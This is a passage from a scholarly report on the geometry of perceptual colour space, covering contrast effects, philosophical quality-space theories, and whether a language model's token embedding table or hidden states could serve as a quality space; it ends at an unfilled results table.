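Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, asked what kind of geometry colour similarity has before asking whether it survives a change of light. They used a theorem about four-sided figures. Take the corners $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, find the midpoint of each side, and then find the midpoint between opposite pairs of these. Both routes end at the same place:

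$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{c+d}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b+c}{2}+\frac{d+a}{2}\right)$$

This holds in any affine space, meaning one where points add like vectors and straight lines have midpoints. Affine geometry is weaker than ordinary geometry because it allows lengths to be compared only along the same line or between parallel lines.

Ennis and Zaidi asked four observers to adjust a coloured rectangle, placed between two others, to the colour midway between them. If such judgements have a consistent geometry, two different sequences of settings should end at the same colour. When observers were told to find the colour most similar to both, the sequences ended at clearly different colours in all but one case, so these judgements had no consistent geometry that could be invariant. When the same observers instead judged the red–green and blue–yellow differences separately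 and went halfway along each, the two sequences agreed for every observer, on both large and small figures. Ennis and Zaidi connect this to Goodman's complaint that similarity depends on the respect in which things are compared. Someone untrained in colour theory has no particular reason to think that white is closer to red than green is.

They tested changes of light only with the red–green and blue–yellow instructions. A second screen and a half-silvered mirror added one of nine coloured lights to the whole display, and observers had two minutes to adapt. The lights had no appreciable effect on where any observer put the midpoints.

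Ennis and Zaidi's midpoint result is good evidence that some colour structure survives a change of lighting, but the test is weaker than it sounds. The added light shifts the measured colour of all three rectangles by the same amount, so the physical midpoint between two of them stays the midpoint. If perceived midpoints matched physical ones exactly, they would have stayed fixed even without adaptation. They don't match exactly, and for three of the observers they lay consistently closer to grey, so the result is still somewhat informative. Midpoints also can't reveal a uniform shift or stretching of all colours, since neither changes which colour lies halfway between two others. Ennis and Zaidi infer positions from midpoints by combining their result with earlier work showing that the boundaries between colour categories stay fixed under changes of light. Any colour inside a category is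 halfway between two boundary colours, so if boundaries and midpoints are both fixed, the interior is too.

The same data are evidence against CIELAB's uniformity. In a uniform space, the perceived midpoint of two colours should match the calculated one. For the large figures, 18 of the 32 perceived midpoints differed significantly from CIELAB's, where chance would produce one or two, and the average error was 5.2 units on the CIE's newer difference formula. For the smaller figures, 47 of 128 differed significantly. Ennis and Zaidi think CIELAB is probably adequate for setting industrial tolerances, where the colours are nearly identical, but should not be used to estimate distances between colours that are far apart. Most pairs in any comparison between a language model and the whole colour solid are far apart, so a mismatch between a model and CIELAB is weak evidence of a mismatch with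 human perception.

A better formula might not fix this, because no single correction would suit everyone. One of the four observers placed midpoints further from grey, while the other three placed them closer to it. Vattuone and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from thresholds. The standard colour solid averages over people and describes colour in only one context.

### Brown, black and the missing dimension

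Brown, which Clark found missing among isolated lights, is the usual counterexample to repertoire invariance. An orange or yellowish light looks brown when its surroundings are much brighter. Black also needs a surround, because complete darkness looks dark grey and a patch looks properly black only next to something lighter. Someone who had seen only single lights in a dark room would never have seen a good part of the colour solid.

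Bimler, Paramei and Izmailov (2008), in *Hue and saturation shifts from spatially induced blackness*, measured how a surrounding white ring changes the apparent colour of a small disc of light. The disc's luminance stayed constant while its colour varied across 25 wavelengths plus white, and the ring's luminance ranged from a fiftieth of the disc's to 20 times as much. Three observers saw each of the 156 combinations 20 times and described the disc with up to three of six words: red, yellow, green, blue, white and black. They used "black" more often for yellow lights as the ring got brighter. Brown wasn't on the list, and yellow with some black is about the closest description the list allowed. Hues shifted too, and a light at 560 nanometres went from equal parts green and yellow to mostly green.

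The researchers scored the similarity of any two discs by how much their descriptions agreed, and used multidimensional scaling to turn the scores into a map. The mismatch between map and data was 19.2% in two dimensions, 8.8% in three, 6.0% in four and 4.8% in five. They chose four dimensions, which they interpreted as red–green, blue–yellow, induced blackness, and lack of saturation. The map therefore distinguished lights that lost their colour by becoming whitish from those that lost it by becoming blackish.

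The four-dimensional map of these discs seems to have one dimension more than the colour solid, but the case for the fourth is not strong. The third dimension brought the largest improvement, and the fourth was chosen partly because it was easy to interpret. The discs also varied in only two ways, wavelength and ring luminance, so the map could be a curved sheet with fewer independent directions than axes. Similarly, a globe needs three dimensions to show the shape of the Earth's surface, although two numbers locate any place on it.

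Colours that people can't match provide better evidence. Colour appearance models assume that an observer who can adjust a patch in three ways can always cancel the effect of its surround. If the space has more than three dimensions, some difference will remain whatever the observer does. Greys are expected to need one dimension, but Logvinenko and Maloney argued in 2006 for two. One represented the reflectance of the surface and the other the intensity of the light falling on it, and the differences on each added up. On their account, two grey cards with the same reflectance can look different if one is in shadow and the other in sunlight, and changing a card won't remove the part of the difference due to the light.

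Vladusich, Lucassen and Cornelissen (2007), in *Brightness and Darkness as Perceptual Dimensions*, doubt that explanation for flat computer displays, where there is no separate lamp to perceive. They suggest that the two dimensions are brightness and darkness, which most theories treat as opposite directions on one line. In their experiment, a grey ring surrounded a dark disc on a light background. The disc made the ring look brighter, and the background made it look darker. Six people adjusted a second ring, in a lower-contrast display, to look the same grey, then rated from 1 to 10 how close they could get to a perfect match.

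The luminances in the experiment show why an exact match might not be possible. In the high-contrast display, the ring is at 30 units, the disc at 10 and the background at 90, so the ring is three times as luminous as the disc and a third as luminous as the background. In the low-contrast display, the disc is at 25 and the background at 36, so a ring at 30 makes each ratio only 1.2. Raising the ring's luminance increases its ratio to the disc but reduces the background's ratio to it. The product of the two ratios stays at 1.44, whereas matching the reference ring on both would require a product of 9. An observer can therefore match the ring's brightness or its darkness but not both. If brightness and darkness simply cancelled, some setting would always match. Ratings of the match fell as the difference in contrast grew, and a two-dimensional model in which darkness counted about twice as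 much as brightness predicted them fairly well.

Low-contrast rings look foggy, and that alone might explain why the rings didn't match. So in another experiment Vladusich and colleagues kept the contrast high in both displays and swapped the light and dark regions instead. People still rated the rings as different at every setting. The model predicted the general shape of the ratings, although for some displays it predicted a near-perfect match that nobody saw. The proposal extends to red and green and to blue and yellow, making six dimensions of colour.

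On this account, each context gives access to only part of the space. Changing the luminance of a ring moves its appearance along a line in the plane of brightness and darkness, and changing the disc and background changes the line. *A Unified Account of Perceptual Layering and Surface Appearance* (2014) generalises the idea, treating a match across displays as the smallest available mismatch between two such lines. Repertoire invariance would then fail for ordinary greys, whether or not it fails for brown.

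### Are uniform surrounds a special case?

Ekroll, Faul and Niederée (2004), in *The peculiar nature of simultaneous colour contrast in uniform surrounds*, found gaps of the same kind with coloured surrounds. An observer saw one patch on a white surround and adjusted another on a blue surround until the two looked as alike as possible. Observers could match vivid blues and yellows with little difficulty, but no patch on the blue surround matched a pale blue on the white one. Any patch bluer than the blue surround looked at least as blue as the surround, and any patch slightly less blue seemed to split into two layers, a yellowish one over a blue one. Ekroll and colleagues call the colours that have no match "missing colours".

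The observers' settings also show the problem they complained about. For a whole range of pale blues, they made the adjustable patch the same colour as its surround, in effect giving up on a match. If those settings were true matches, all the pale blues would match the same patch, and so would have to match one another. But when the researchers put the same blues on identical surrounds, observers easily told them apart.

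For their law for surrounds, Vattuone and colleagues assume that every patch on a surround looks the same as some uniform field of colour. This lets them reduce six numbers, three for the patch and three for the surround, to three. Their procedure always ends with a best choice between two candidates, so it would return an answer even if no true match existed. They report that people find such matches feasible, and they kept to fairly unsaturated colours. Olkkonen and Ekroll say the evidence on whether three dimensions are enough is mixed. Many studies mention no trouble with matching, while others report a great deal. The trouble seems to go away when each eye sees a different surround and the brain fuses the two.

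Ekroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with five observers and two surrounds made of many small coloured dots, one with the same average colour as a uniform violet and the other with that of a uniform white. The gaps vanished or nearly did. For each observer, the short-wavelength cone signals from matching patches differed by a constant factor, between 1.21 and 1.26. With the uniform surrounds, the settings fell close to the same line except in the region of the missing colours. Ekroll and colleagues infer that a mild rescaling operates everywhere and that uniform surrounds add a second, peculiar effect, so they don't conclude that all colour needs extra dimensions.

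They suggest that the peculiarity arises because fog is the main source of large uniform areas in nature, which are otherwise rare. A patch that differs only slightly from a perfectly even surround may therefore look like something seen through a coloured haze, which would account for the two layers. *Spatial Induction in Color Scission* (2021) argues against this explanation because surrounds shift colours even where no impression of transparency is possible, as when an opaque patch moves across a background, so transparency can't be the general cause of contrast. But the difference between uniform and varied surrounds doesn't depend on the haze explanation. It also fits the everyday observation that an object moving in front of a multicoloured background hardly changes colour (discussed by Olkkonen and Ekroll), whereas a bird crossing the clouds at twilight does.

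The reply is stronger against the missing colours than against some claims of extra dimensions. People couldn't match the rings that Vladusich and colleagues used, even though the rings had two different neighbours and high contrast, but those displays were also flat and very simple. Ekroll and colleagues tested the dots with one pair of average colours, which differed only on the blue–yellow axis, so their result is limited evidence for a claim about natural scenes.

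Taken at face value, their numbers imply that a colour's position in a varied scene shifts with its surround, but not far. The violet surround had about 2.8 times the short-wavelength signal of the white one. If the visual system attributed that whole difference to lighting, matching patches would differ by the same factor. They differed by a factor of 1.21 to 1.26, about a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale. Every colour tested on one surround had a match on the other, so the same set of colours is available on both. The distances between colours may also be preserved. Vattuone and colleagues found that thresholds along this axis rise roughly linearly with the signal. If they rise in strict proportion to it, multiplying every signal by 1.2 moves every colour by the same number of JNDs and leaves the distances unchanged.

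On a uniform surround, human colour is not fully invariant in any of the three ways. Patches shift in colour, perceived distances between colours close to the surround's grow, and some pale colours can no longer be seen. The mid-grey background that the CIE prescribes is uniform, as was the grey screen on which Hong and colleagues measured their thresholds. Ekroll and colleagues think that even a neutral uniform surround prevents people from seeing the palest colours, because a patch just different enough to be visible already has a definite hue. Colours near mid-grey, where laboratories find the finest discrimination, are therefore the most likely to look different when the background changes.

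## What quality-space theories require of a similarity structure

If a patch's apparent colour changes with its background, a chart of patches can't also be a chart of the colours people experience unless it includes a rule about backgrounds. Rosenthal has a reply to this objection from simultaneous contrast, and thinks a chart of stimuli does give us a chart of mental qualities. Other philosophers build the space differently, or doubt that people need two qualities to tell two stimuli apart. These disagreements affect which kinds of invariance a quality space needs.

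### Rosenthal's argument

Rosenthal's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who can tell two stimuli apart must have a different mental quality in response to each. If both produced the same quality, the person would have nothing to tell them apart by.
2. JND tests yield a map of all the stimuli that a person can discriminate.
3. Any difference between qualities that a person could be aware of corresponds to a difference between stimuli that the person can discriminate.
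4. So the map of discriminable stimuli is also a map of the person's mental qualities.

Without the third premise, a person might have extra qualities that no discrimination test could reveal. Rosenthal thinks the evidence suggests instead that people discriminate more finely than they realise. *Qualities and Consciousness* (Rosenthal, 2023) describes an experiment by Diana Raffman in which people saw adjacent patches whose wavelengths gradually increased, in steps too small to notice. Whenever they judged two neighbours to be the same, they adjusted the hue of a disc to match the pair. Their settings rose more or less in step with the wavelengths. We would expect some rise, because patches far apart in such a series can differ noticeably, but it is surprising that the rise was fairly systematic even though people had called each pair identical.

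Clark supports something like the first premise with an argument about information. If two stimuli produce the same sensory state, no later stage of processing can recover the difference between them. Sensory states must therefore have at least as much structure as the discriminations that depend on them. They could have more, but Clark sees no reason to suppose so.

Matching also raises a problem because it isn't transitive. Suppose patches X, Y and Z are at 0, 0.7 and 1.4 on some scale, and the smallest difference people can detect is 1. X matches Y and Y matches Z, but X doesn't match Z. If matching patches always produced the same quality, X and Z would have to share one. Berger, in *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, adopts a rule that Rosenthal took from Goodman. Under this rule, two stimuli count as the same only if they match all the same stimuli. X and Y then differ, because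 Z matches Y but not X. The rule solves the problem, but it makes whether X and Y share a quality depend on a third patch, even when nobody is looking at it.

### Contrast and the choice of a background

Simultaneous contrast seems to break the link between stimuli and qualities. So does background knowledge, since a grey picture of a banana can look slightly yellow because people know what colour bananas are. Rosenthal replies that he wants a space that contains every quality in a person's repertoire, and isn't trying to say which quality will occur in which circumstances. He adds that JND testing can easily avoid these effects.

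A repertoire doesn't have to show which of its members will occur next, just as a list of the notes on a piano doesn't have to show which note someone will play next. Rosenthal therefore doesn't need what this report calls position invariance. He doesn't need a permanently fixed repertoire either, because he expects people's discriminative abilities to vary with time and circumstances, and so treats each space as belonging to one individual at one time.

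His claim that testing can avoid contrast is harder to defend. Rosenthal himself points out that whenever we see a colour, there is a boundary between it and the colours around it. Filling someone's whole visual field with one uniform colour tends to cause disorientation and hallucinations, so an experimenter can't remove the surround and can only choose which one to use. A completely dark surround rules out brown and black, while a uniform coloured one seems to rule out some pale colours. The two parts of the reply therefore conflict, because the space is supposed to contain every quality a person can have, but a test designed to avoid contrast excludes the displays in which some of those qualities occur.

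Berger, who shares most of Rosenthal's theory, accepts that every quality space is relative to some set of viewing conditions. He thinks the standard conditions are something like daylight, a neutral background and a healthy, attentive adult viewer. In his view, this choice isn't arbitrary, because the right conditions are those in which people can discriminate the most colours.

Vattuone and colleagues found that thresholds for telling colours apart are lowest when the surround matches the patches. A red surround should therefore be best for distinguishing reds, and a grey one for distinguishing greys. We could choose the single surround that gives the most distinctions, which might well be neutral, but the resulting map would understate how finely people can distinguish vivid reds. Or we could test each pair of colours on its own best surround. That would give the most distinctions overall,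 but the map would combine results from different surrounds, so it wouldn't describe any single context in which people see colours.

Rosenthal could instead count a patch together with its surround as one stimulus. An orange patch on a dark surround and the same patch on a very bright one would then be two stimuli, so orange and brown would both get places on the map. But people could tell many of these displays apart by the surround alone, so the experimenter would have to ask them to compare only the patches. Discrimination would then lose its advantage over similarity, which is that nobody has to specify in what respect things differ. Hidden states raise the same problem. A model's states for "red" may differ between "Her hair is red" and "The wine is red" because they carry information about hair or wine, not because the model treats the two reds differently.

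### Detecting a difference without two qualities

On the usual view, people see that two adjacent patches differ in colour by responding to each one and comparing the responses. People can discriminate well over a million coloured surfaces, so on this view they would need over a million different responses. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, thinks the number of responses may be closer to a hundred, though he offers this figure only as an illustration.

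Papineau proposes that colour vision has two mechanisms. A surface classifier puts each surface into a category such as orange or olive green, and a difference detector responds directly to contrasts between neighbouring regions. The classifier can put two patches in the same category, orange, while the detector registers that the left one is redder. If he is right, the first premise of Rosenthal's argument is false, at least for conscious qualities. With a million discriminable surfaces and a hundred classifier responses, the average response would cover 10,000 surfaces. A JND map would then mostly show the sensitivity of the difference detector.

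Some evidence supports this proposal. When people see colours one after another, they can reliably tell only a few dozen apart. The usual explanation is that they forget the exact shade, but Papineau suggests that they may never have had a response that precise, though he accepts that memory could also play a part. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing only black, white and grey, yet they can easily find a boundary between two surfaces that differ only in wavelength. Their difference detector seems to still work without the classifier. The proposal also explains patches X, Y and Z. The detector responds to the large step between X and Z but not to the small steps between neighbours. We therefore don't need to find a quality that X shares with Y, and Y with Z, but X doesn't share with Z.

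The detector can't easily explain every fine discrimination, because people can compare patches that don't touch, as they did in Vattuone and colleagues' odd-one-out task. Papineau could reply that each patch shares an edge with the same background, and that people compare the contrasts at those edges. But then each patch does produce its own fine-grained response to its contrast with the background. This would give Rosenthal the two different states he needs, although their values would depend on the background.

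Rosenthal could also reply that qualities needn't be conscious. Papineau agrees that both mechanisms receive finely graded information about wavelength, and denies only that conscious states preserve it, so Rosenthal could call the earlier states unconscious qualities. He argues that if processing below the level of the mind could explain unconscious discrimination, it could explain conscious discrimination too, and conscious qualities would have no role. This is less of a problem for Papineau, whose conscious categories still have a function, such as telling ripe cherries from unripe ones. Much of the remaining dispute is about which states should be called mental.

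Another objection is that the visual system may use a limited range of responses and reassign them as the scene changes. Suppose it has ten levels of response to lightness. In a dim room it spreads them over luminances from 1 to 10, and in a bright room over luminances from 100 to 1,000. A person could distinguish ten luminances in each room, or twenty altogether, with only ten qualities. The same objection applies to Clark's switch, since four wires can serve six people in turn, though not all at once.

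Rosenthal's argument still works within either room, because ten distinguishable luminances need ten qualities. The problem arises when both rooms are put on one map. The argument therefore supports a separate map for each context, but it does not establish which places on different maps represent the same quality. Experimenters can ask people to match patches across contexts, though Ekroll and colleagues' observers sometimes found that no match existed.

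### A space without stimuli

Clark defines qualities by their similarities to one another, without mentioning stimuli. On this account, orange is the colour midway between red and yellow, complementary to turquoise, and more like either red or yellow than like turquoise. Red, yellow and turquoise are defined in the same way, so the colours can only be defined together. Experimenters still need stimuli to discover the ordering, because people compare colour patches and not qualities, but the particular patches don't matter once the ordering is known.

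One reason to leave stimuli out is that physically different lights can look the same, and another is that the same light doesn't always look the same. Clark compares identifying a quality to identifying a femur. No two people's femurs have exactly the same shape, but anyone who knows some anatomy can find the femur in a skeleton by its position relative to the other bones.

This theory is compatible with simultaneous contrast because it requires only that the structure of similarities among qualities stay the same. A new background changes which quality a patch presents, but orange remains between red and yellow. Clark allows that every stimulus could come to present a different quality, so stimuli need not keep their positions in the quality space. The distances between stimuli can change too, since two patches can come to present qualities that are further apart.

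Experimenters always collect similarities in some context. If two patches are 4 just-noticeable differences apart on one background and 7 on another, the patches may have moved within a fixed space, or the space itself may have stretched. We need matches across contexts to tell which.

Rosenthal objects that Clark's approach makes each quality depend on its relations to every other quality, and he sees no good reason for such holism. He prefers "highly local" relations, where each quality is the one that enables a person to discriminate a particular stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours. If someone became able to see a few extra vivid greens, the structure that defines red would change slightly on Clark's account, whereas on Rosenthal's only the greens next to the new ones would be affected.

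Local relations can't identify a quality by themselves. Any shade well inside the colour solid, whether a dull red or a dull blue, has neighbours in every direction. Rosenthal can distinguish the two because his definition refers to the stimulus. But a stimulus picks out a quality only against some background, so he has to specify a context. Clark can leave the context open, but he needs the whole structure. Berger favours building the map from discriminations but still identifies each colour by its place relative to all the others, so a theorist who uses JNDs doesn't have to accept Rosenthal's localism.

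### Relations now present, or the whole structure

Clark concludes that qualities are relational even though they don't seem to be, but the examples involve two kinds of relation. A person can see black only while also seeing something lighter, but can see red with nothing green in view, as long as they are capable of seeing green. This raises the question of whether both kinds of relation affect what an experience is like.

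In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea discuss two views of which relations between qualities people experience. One is the instantiated-relations hypothesis, which holds that people experience relations only among the qualities they are experiencing at the time. Fleming and Shea compare a quality to the level of mercury in a thermometer. A reading of 20 degrees belongs to a scale on which 30 is higher, but the mercury at 20 doesn't represent 30 or how far away it is.

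On the whole-structure hypothesis, relations to all the other possible qualities are part of what each experience is like. Similarly, the blue dot on a phone's map shows where the user is relative to every other place on the screen. If someone crops the map, the dot stays where it was but represents less. Fleming and Shea attribute a view of this kind to Hakwan Lau, and say it implies that a creature that could only ever see one kind of flash wouldn't see it as having any particular colour.

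Fleming and Shea also describe an experiment that could separate the hypotheses. Researchers would alter the part of the brain that responds to colour, then artificially recreate the exact pattern of activity that used to accompany seeing a colour such as red. The experience should be the same as before if people experience only the relations among the qualities they have at the time, and different if the whole structure matters. The activity has to be identical because both sides accept that altering the brain can change the activity a stimulus produces. They compare an ordinary causal change to cutting a piece out of a rubber map, which makes the rest of the map change shape. The whole-structure hypothesis concerns changes more like cutting a paper map, where the rest keeps its shape.

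The evidence so far is inconclusive. Fleming and Shea cite a study by Song and colleagues in which training designed to strengthen the connections between two points in people's visual field also changed how far apart other, untrained points looked. This is intriguing, but the training may simply have changed the activity that those other points produced.

According to Fleming and Shea, Rosenthal holds the instantiated-relations view because he thinks people can appreciate the relation between two qualities that occur together but not between qualities that occur at different times. Even if people experience only the relations among qualities that are present, a theory can still define each quality by its place among all the possible ones. Clark makes a similar point about a man who sees a red patch. The shade he sees has a place in the space, but he doesn't have to see it as having that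 place.

### Does a standing structure have to be the embedding table?

On the instantiated-relations hypothesis, only relations among present qualities matter, so we should look in a language model for states that occur together. When the model processes "The wine is red", it has a hidden state for each of the four tokens at each layer, and the distances between these states are the available relations. The static embeddings of the four tokens also occur together, so the hypothesis is compatible with using static embeddings, but it makes tokens absent from the text irrelevant to the relations the system could experience.

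If the whole structure matters, we should look for something that exists whether or not the model is processing a particular token. The embedding table is the obvious candidate because it has a row for "turquoise" even when nobody has typed the word, whereas hidden states exist only while the model is running. The whole-structure hypothesis may therefore seem to favour the table.

This inference overlooks the rest of the weights. Fleming and Shea admit that it may seem strange for merely possible experiences to affect an actual one. Their explanation is that the brain network that would produce the other experiences is itself actual. The same is true of a trained transformer. Its attention and feed-forward weights are as fixed as its table, and together they determine every hidden state that any text would produce. Let $F_\ell(x)$ be the hidden state of the last token of text $x$ at layer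 $\ell$. The set of all possible states at that layer is

$$S_\ell = \{F_\ell(x) : x \text{ is a text the model can process}\}$$

The set of states a layer can produce doesn't change from one text to the next, so static embeddings and context-dependent hidden states both provide standing structures. At layer 0, leaving aside any position vectors, this set, $S_0$, is the embedding table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $S_0$ has at most 100,000 points, while three-token texts alone could produce up to $10^{15}$ points at a later layer.

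On Fleming and Shea's account, a quality space doesn't require every state to be stored, because the network plus the current pattern of activity is enough. The brain presumably doesn't store an experience of every shade. Hidden states could therefore form a quality space even though nobody has computed most of the $10^{15}$ of them, whereas the embedding table is stored in the model.

A more serious worry is that $S_\ell$ may be too disorderly to serve as a map. We can test this by comparing the parts of it that belong to different contexts. If we replace "red" in "The wine is red" with every other token in turn, the resulting hidden states form the repertoire for the context "The wine is". We can do the same for "Her hair is". If the two repertoires have the same arrangement, something like a single map underlies both. If they don't, the model's standing structure has context built into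 it, and a theorist who cares about the whole structure has to decide whether that means one context's repertoire or all of them.

Changing the table also shows how strong the whole-structure hypothesis is. If someone overwrites the row for "turquoise" and then runs "Her hair is red" through the model, every hidden state will be the same as before, because the text never uses that row. Yet if the hypothesis is true and the table is the structure, the quality for "red" is different. On Rosenthal's local account, it would be different only if "turquoise" were one of the nearest neighbours of "red". The model's ability to distinguish "turquoise" from other tokens may well have changed, but that would affect only how it processes other texts.

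### Sparse and smooth coding

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that, according to various scientific theories, might indicate consciousness in an AI system. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) explains that these indicators are meant to help people update their credences. One of them is "sparse and smooth coding" that generates a quality space.

This indicator comes from Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory. As Fleming and Shea summarize it, a sensory signal becomes conscious when a higher-order mechanism classifies it as reflecting the outside world rather than noise or imagination. The mechanism uses a kind of index to refer to sensory states, and the similarities among the indices give an experience its qualitative character.

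A code is sparse if each stimulus activates only a few units. It is smooth if similar stimuli activate overlapping sets of units, so that a small change in the stimulus makes a small change in the code. For example, twenty units could each be tuned to a different hue, with hue 5 activating units 4, 5 and 6 at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and every other hue producing the same pattern around its own unit. The cosine similarity between the pattern for hue 5 and those for hues 6, 7 and 8 is then 0.67, 0.17 and 0, so the similarities in the code reproduce the order of nearby hues. If each hue activated only its own unit, the code would be even sparser, but every pair of different hues would have a similarity of 0, and the similarities would not distinguish near hues from distant ones.

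A code can satisfy the indicator whether or not it changes with context. If a new background shifts every pattern by one unit, so that hue 5 produces the pattern that hue 6 produced before, position invariance fails, but the code remains exactly as sparse and smooth. If the background instead widens each pattern from three units to five, the hues move closer together in the code. Distance invariance then fails too, but the code is still fairly sparse and smooth.

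Fleming and Shea think Lau's theory has trouble with the whole-structure hypothesis, even though Lau seems to endorse something like it. If the similarities among the theory's indices give experience its character, the higher-order mechanism has to reproduce the structure of the entire space, not just the part in use. Theories in which that mechanism merely lets sensory states through don't have this problem. Lau's theory might seem to favour a standing structure despite this problem, because an index works rather like an address, which can stay the same while activity at the location changes.

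The indicator is also harder to apply to a language model than it sounds. Smoothness is easy to define for hues because there is always another hue between two that differ. There may be no token between "red" and "orange", so we may be unable to change one gradually into the other and check whether the static vector changes gradually too. We could define smoothness as similar tokens having similar vectors, but we would then need an independent measure of which tokens are similar. Sparseness is a problem for both candidates because static vectors and hidden states usually have non-zero values in nearly every entry. A more recent list, in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), keeps smoothness but not sparseness. It includes a world model with "a smooth representational space", which makes smoothness a feature of how a system represents its environment. That also leaves open whether a token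 should have the same place in every text.

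## The token embedding table as the quality space

The token embedding table is the simplest candidate for a language model's quality space because it gives each token the same position in every text. It is also the easiest to study, because anyone who downloads an open model can read every row. But the table counts as a quality space only if the distances between its rows are meaningful, and that depends on how training positions the rows.

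### How training arranges the rows

Before training, the rows are random, so "red" is no more likely to be close to "orange" than to "Tuesday". At each point in the training text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights, including the table, to raise the probability of the token that came next.

To make a prediction, the model compares its last hidden state with an output vector for each token. If $\Theta(X)$ is the hidden state after text $X$ and $E_v$ is the output vector for token $v$, the probability of $v$ is proportional to

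$$\exp(E_v \cdot \Theta(X))$$

Suppose "crimson" and "scarlet" are about equally likely after every text. Their output vectors must then give about the same product with every hidden state, and vectors that do this are usually close together. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, turns this idea into a theorem, using a measure of how much two tokens differ in the texts that come before them. In this invented example, colour words follow only three texts, and each row shows how a word's occurrences divide among them.

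| | "Her lipstick is" | "The fire engine is" | "His uniform is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| crimson | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| scarlet | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| navy | 0.04 | 0 | 0.96 |

To find the overlap between two words, multiply their shares in each column, take the square root of each product and add up the results. The overlap is 0.96 for crimson and scarlet but only 0.16 for crimson and navy. The squared Hellinger distance, $\Gamma$, is 1 minus the overlap, so it is 0.04 for the first pair and 0.84 for the second. Wang proves that

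$$\sqrt{\Gamma} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-B^2 D^2/8}} + \sqrt{\epsilon/p}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two output vectors, $B$ is a constant that depends on the hidden states, $\epsilon$ is the average error of the model's predictions, and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. A lower bound has the same form, with a smaller constant and the error term subtracted. If prediction were perfect, tokens with identical contexts would get identical vectors, and tokens with very different contexts would have to be far apart.

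The error term limits how much this guarantees. If "red" is one token in 5,000, $\sqrt{\epsilon/p}$ is more than 1 unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.0002, and $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ can never be more than 1. Real models are very unlikely to be that accurate. So the theorem explains why tokens with similar uses tend to end up close together, but it guarantees little about any particular colour word. In Wang's simulation, with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between distance in the table and difference in contexts was 0.79.

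Wang also points out that different sets of token vectors can predict equally well. Suppose three tokens have output vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the hidden state is (2, 3). The dot products are 5, 7 and 8. If the first coordinate of every token vector is multiplied by 10 and the rest of the network divides the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10, the dot products stay the same, and so does every prediction. But the distance between the first and second tokens grows from 1 to 10, while the distance between the first and third stays at 1. Two models could therefore behave identically and have quite different distances in their tables, which is awkward for defining qualities by what a system can discriminate.

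Wang's theorem is about output vectors, which are not always the rows of the embedding table. Some models are "tied", meaning they use one table for both, and others learn two. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber et al., 2025) reports that the smaller Llama 3 models are tied, while the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights are not. In a model with two tables, the output vector for "red" depends on what tends to come before the word, while its row in the embedding table has to help predict what comes after it, such as "wine" or "hair". That row also passes through every layer before it affects a prediction, and the layers can compensate for many different arrangements of the rows. We should therefore expect training to constrain an untied embedding table less than an output table.

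Training on text can still produce shapes that look like perceptual ones. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies older word-embedding models, which give each word one vector based on how often it occurs near each other word. It proves that if how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, the two largest components of the months' vectors are a sine and a cosine of the time of year. The months therefore form a circle, with smaller ripples from the other components. The researchers found this circle in vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle remained even when they removed all the data on months occurring together, because months also occur near seasonal words, such as "December" near "ski" and "August" near "beach".

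Hue is also circular, and Karkada and colleagues list it as another case, although their experiments covered only time and place. Colour words might get their arrangement from the words they occur with, such as "sky" and "blood". But words for opposite colours also share many contexts, since "The car is red" and "The car is blue" are both ordinary sentences, and this should pull their vectors together even though the colours don't look alike.

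### The argument for the table

The case for treating the table as a quality space goes roughly like this:

1. A quality space is a standing structure, which exists whether or not the perceiver is perceiving anything.
2. It has a place for every stimulus that the perceiver can tell apart, with similar stimuli close together.
3. The perceiver tells stimuli apart by means of the differences between their places.
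4. The embedding table is fixed, has a row for every token, puts tokens with similar uses close together, and provides the vector from which every later state of a token starts.
5. So the embedding table is a quality space for tokens.

The best part of this argument is the end of premise 4. If "crimson" and "scarlet" had identical rows, swapping one for the other in any text would not change the output of any layer. Clark makes the same point about sensory states. The row also remains part of every later hidden state, since the layers only add to it.

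However, an arbitrary code would pass the same test. Each product in a supermarket has its own barcode, which determines how the checkout processes it, but milk's barcode is no closer to cream's than to shampoo's. The table is a better candidate for the quality space than a set of barcodes only if its distances track some similarity that the model uses.

The token embedding table is fixed, but this is a weaker reason to treat it as the quality space than it seems. Colour patches don't keep fixed positions in the human colour solid, and the rest of a model's weights are as fixed as the table.

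### Colour descriptions at layer 0

The most direct test of whether the table's distances resemble human colour similarity comes from Loyola and colleagues. One of their datasets has 8,521 colour descriptions, mostly plain ones like "dark green", in ten languages (4,677 are in English). Another has 21,364 names that users of a website invented, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages. A third consists of 122 Munsell chips. Every item has CIELAB coordinates. They ran the descriptions through five text-only models (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2) and the vision-language model PaliGemma 2. These are all small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

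Their main measure is centred kernel alignment, which compares two tables of pairwise distances. The first step turns each distance $D_{ij}$ into a similarity:

$$K_{ij} = \exp(-D_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma^2)$$

The scale $\sigma$ is the median distance in that table. A pair at half the median distance gets a similarity of 0.88, a pair at the median gets 0.61, and a pair at twice the median gets 0.14. The next step subtracts the row and column averages, so that a uniform level of similarity doesn't affect the score. The score is the sum of the products of matching cells, divided by a factor that makes a perfect match equal to 1. A score near 0 means the two tables have little in common.

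The Munsell chips scored higher than the descriptions, but small samples can inflate this measure. To check for this, Loyola and colleagues drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions. They also split the full English set by whether a description contained one of the 11 basic colour terms, such as "red" or "brown". Of these descriptions, 2,916 contained a basic term and 1,761 did not, although the smaller Gemma model was tested on only 27 of each.

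| Model | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at last layer | Best score, with basic term | Best score, without |
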